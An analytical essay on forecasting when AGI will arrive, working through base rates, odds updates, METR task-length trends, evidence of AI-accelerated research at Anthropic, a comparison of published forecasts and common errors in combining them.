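The calculation is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 2.6 percent chance means odds of 2.6 to 97.4, or about 1 to 37. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI systems like today's would be ten times as likely if AGI were coming within ten years as if it weren't. She multiplies her odds by ten to get 10 to 37, which is a probability of 10/47, or about 21 percent. If she starts from 5.6 percent, odds of about 1 to 17 become 10 to 17, or about 37 percent.

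The table repeats this for other judgements of the evidence. The 0.9 percent column uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range.

| How much likelier today's evidence is if AGI is within ten years | Starting from 0.9% | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 5.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| 10 times | 8% | 21% | 37% |
| 30 times | 21% | 44% | 64% |
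| 100 times | 48% | 73% | 86% |

Multiplying the odds by ten turns Davidson's range of starting points into probabilities between 8 and 37 percent. Someone who starts at 2.6 percent but is unsure whether to use a factor of 3 or 100 could end up anywhere from 7 to 73 percent. People who follow AI closely disagree about the evidence by that much, and this affects the answer more than their choice of base rate.

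A forecaster can't look up the right factor but can break it into smaller guesses. The base rates in this example come from Davidson's formula with 1/300, and the guesses about the evidence are only illustrative.

| When AGI arrives | Base rate | Chance of seeing AI like today's | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.6% | 50% | 22% |
| 2037 to 2050 | 3.5% | 30% | 18% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 10.6% | 10% | 18% |
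| Later or never | 83.3% | 3% | 42% |

Each updated probability is the base rate times the chance in the third column, divided by the sum of these products for all four rows. These guesses amount to a factor of a little over ten. The result is sensitive to the 3 percent in the last row, which is the chance that researchers would have built systems as good as GPT-6 Astra even though AGI was still at least 74 years away. There are no past cases from which to estimate this chance. If the forecaster doubles it to 6 percent, her probability for 2036 falls from 22 to 16 percent, and if she cuts it to 1 percent, her probability rises to 31 percent.

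It is also hard to tell from this kind of evidence whether AGI will arrive in one decade or the next. Even if today's systems ruled out every date after 2050, the other guesses in the table would still give only a 56 percent chance of AGI by 2036. This is because similar systems would probably exist now even if AGI were not coming until the 2040s.

### Task lengths and combined scores

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks and rates each one by how long it took people to complete. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time or, in a stricter version, 80 percent of the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months.

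METR's staff updated the chart on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that the time horizon of recent models, including Astra, is about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about ten working weeks by late 2027. But these figures are second-hand, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

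The trend is strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train a model on them by rewarding its successes. The same update included tasks that depend more on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends on this kind of judgement, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do any task that takes a researcher a week.

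The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside AI companies. On tasks that employees gave to AI, models succeeded 80 percent of the time only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

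Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular subject might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, closing a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months. Naam found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the delay could be much longer. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the growth rate, especially since employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve. But these tasks are closer than METR's to the work that AI would have to automate, so the gap is a good reason to give the task-length trend a smaller factor.

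Combined indexes reduce the influence of any one strange benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many test results into one score, and Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on a different index, from Artificial Analysis, in November with a score of 65. Neither index has a score that marks AGI, so a 65 doesn't mean that the model is 65 percent of the way there. A forecaster who extrapolates from either index needs a separate argument for which score would count as AGI.

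### AI systems doing AI research

If AI is speeding up AI research, a forecaster who extends past trends will predict too late a date. The most detailed evidence of this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

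METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

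METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Anthropic may therefore have partly been catching up with its competitors. METR's staff saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and weren't confident.

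Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

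*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. This figure is the most striking but also the least reliable, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait days for an experiment to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

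METR ruled out only one other explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training compute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If they are right, AI contributed less than METR concluded. Even so, METR's investigation is better evidence about AI-assisted research than any benchmark, because its staff looked directly at the process that short forecasts assume will speed up.

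These measures shouldn't each get a full factor of their own, because the same models produced all three results, often on similar tasks. If a forecaster gives task lengths, index scores and faster research a factor of three each and multiplies them as if they were independent, the combined factor of 27 raises her estimate from 2.6 percent to 42 percent. If the second and third results added no new information, the right factor would be three, and her estimate would rise only to 7 percent. The right estimate is somewhere between 7 and 42 percent.

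### Current forecasts

Forecasters don't all define the event they are dating. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without a definition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts this with a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined AGI before asking for a date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the AI Futures Project team that earlier produced AI 2027, also defines its milestones. The older Metaculus dates in the table come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the newer ones come from Metaculus's question list.

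| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 | 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | Even odds by 2098 | 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May 2026 | AI outperforms a top-10-percent expert on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 | None given |
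| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which must pass a set of tests | August 2028 | 2028 in October 2022 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A stricter version that includes robotics | October 2032 | 2040 in October 2022 |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones | Likely during 2027 | Daniel Kokotajlo in August: even odds before 2029 |
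| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | None given |

Most dates have moved earlier, but Metaculus's date for weakly general AI has hardly changed in almost four years. The AI Impacts dates are the oldest in the table, since the researchers answered before any of the 2025 and 2026 results. Sarma and colleagues point out that the date for AI taking over every occupation moved 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The respondents can't have learned that much in a year, which suggests that few of them had a settled view.

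The institute's panel median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute's June summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, puts the chance of that at 80 percent and gives 2050 as the median if it happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or about 40 percent, so the median without the condition is later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The jump in November came mainly from METR's report, which the project took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is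 roughly the result if AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9.

The forecasters used several methods to estimate when an AI could replace human researchers. Extending the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good research directions gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027.

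The February date deserves the least weight of these. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance, so the simulated futures that match it are few and unusual. Because the model gave the speed-up such a low probability, its other assumptions may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the mistake highly preliminary, and they published it quickly because they thought the matter urgent. The various methods also don't confirm one another much, since most depend on data from Anthropic.

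Leaders at Google DeepMind also now expect AGI sooner. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecast. In late November Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. Many of those results still lacked independent checks.

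### Correcting one forecast twice

The AI Impacts median for HLMI is a good forecast to try correcting with the track record, because many researchers contributed to it and HLMI is clearly defined. The median date is 2042, a wait of 18 years from 2024.

- **With a ratio from the 1960s:** Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast of machines that could do any human work has a ratio of at least 3.3. Multiplying 18 years by 3.3 gives 59 years, or 2083 at the earliest.
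- **With a ratio from 2022 to 2025:** In the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecast for olympiad gold had a ratio of about 0.4. Multiplying 18 years by 0.4 gives seven years, or 2031.

The two corrected dates are 52 years apart, and neither is a reliable estimate. Simon's ratio comes from one unusually optimistic man and is only a minimum. Donald Michie's 1972 survey is a closer match because it also covered a group of researchers. The ratio for its median respondent is at least 1.3, which would move 2042 only to about 2047. Since 1.3 is also a minimum, 2047 isn't a best estimate.

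The olympiad ratio is low partly because of when the forecasts were scored. By mid-2025, about three years had passed since the tournament. The experts had expected olympiad gold to take eight years, so if it arrived by then, its ratio had to be 0.4 or less. Events that take longer than forecast will have higher ratios, but those ratios can't be calculated until the events happen. The first ratios from any recent set of long forecasts will therefore be biased towards fast progress. HLMI also differs from the olympiad in covering many tasks without checkable answers.

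A multiplier also adds the fewest years to the shortest forecasts, though these might need the largest correction. If AI Futures expects AI to replace human researchers in about a year, Simon's ratio moves that date only to early 2030. Todd found that what AI company leaders had predicted for the next six months mostly took six to 18 months, which is more relevant to such short forecasts. Applying that ratio to a one-year forecast gives a range from late 2027 to late 2029. But Todd's finding covers claims about the near future of existing products, so it is weak evidence about a step as large as replacing every researcher.

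### How much the old failures should still count

People who still discount short timelines can point out that the early researchers also had direct evidence. Simon was right about what his theorem-proving program could do but wrong about how much work remained. Forecasters who infer AGI in 2027 from a one-week time horizon are reasoning the same way, and METR's judgement tasks show where that inference might fail. The AI Futures authors' forecasts are another reason for caution, because they have changed direction and moved by years within twelve months, so the dates are imprecise.

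The base rate helps show how strong the evidence must be to support a forecast that AGI will arrive soon. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2027 alone is 1 in 370. To reach the AI Futures estimates of 35 to 65 percent for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, a forecaster would have to think today's evidence is about 200 to 700 times more likely if such an AI were coming in 2027 than if it weren't. That milestone is harder to reach than Davidson's AGI, so the true ratio would have to be higher.

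Those who think direct evidence now outweighs the track record can reply that large adjustments to a base rate are normal when people can see an event approaching. By January 1969 astronauts had orbited the Moon, and it was reasonable to expect a landing that year whatever the base rate for new forms of transport. It would also be strange to rely only on Davidson's deliberately uninformed starting probability in 2026. Forecasters now have years of benchmark scores to extrapolate from, which Simon lacked, and most of their recent errors in predicting those scores were underestimates.

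The second group argues more convincingly that the estimate should be far above 2.6 percent, because a method that gives nearly the same answer whether AI can barely play chess or can prove the Riemann hypothesis leaves out something important. The first group's argument about 2027 is stronger, though, because nobody has yet shown that success on checkable tasks brings the judgement that independent research requires. The old failures are most useful as a reason to ask for that evidence before using a factor in the hundreds. The case for a very large factor will be much stronger if AI-designed tests start to satisfy METR's staff, or if success rates on real tasks inside AI companies begin to follow the benchmark trend.

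### Common errors

A forecaster can easily count the growth of computing power twice. When Davidson defines a trial as an increase in computing power, his model already includes that growth and gives about a 6 percent chance of AGI by 2036, instead of 2.6 percent. If the forecaster starts from 6 percent and multiplies the odds by ten, partly because training runs have become so large, she gets 39 percent but double-counts the growth. She could instead start from 2.6 percent and keep the factor of ten, which gives 21 percent. Or she could start from 6 percent and count only evidence that doesn't follow from bigger training runs, such as METR's finding about AI-assisted research. If that evidence justifies multiplying the odds by three, she gets 16 percent.

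Another mistake is to correct a forecast that already allows for past optimism. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave 2060 as their median date for advanced AI, and Hadshar lists the poor record of earlier AI predictions among the participants' reasons for expecting a long wait. Multiplying their wait by Simon's ratio would correct for past optimism twice. Lowering Davidson's 2.6 percent because AI researchers have failed for 70 years would be the same mistake, since the formula already includes those failures.

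Comparing forecasts that use different definitions can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. The superforecasters' 2060 date was for a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13 percent, with AGI defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or would change the world as profoundly. They put the chance of transformative AI by then at 3.8 percent, defining it as world output growing by more than 15 percent in a year. Comparing the 2060 date with another group's forecast of transformative AI would therefore badly misrepresent the superforecasters' views.

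Even one person's dates can be different statistics: one may be the most likely year and another the median, the date by which they see a 50 percent chance of arrival. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median could easily be 2031. According to Longterm Wiki, several newspapers compared the AI Futures forecasters' old most likely year with their new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

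Forecasts are also hard to compare when they depend on different conditions. The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, with support from several rivals. Suppose a forecaster accepts a 50 percent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50 percent, or 35 percent, which is the figure to compare with a forecast without that condition.
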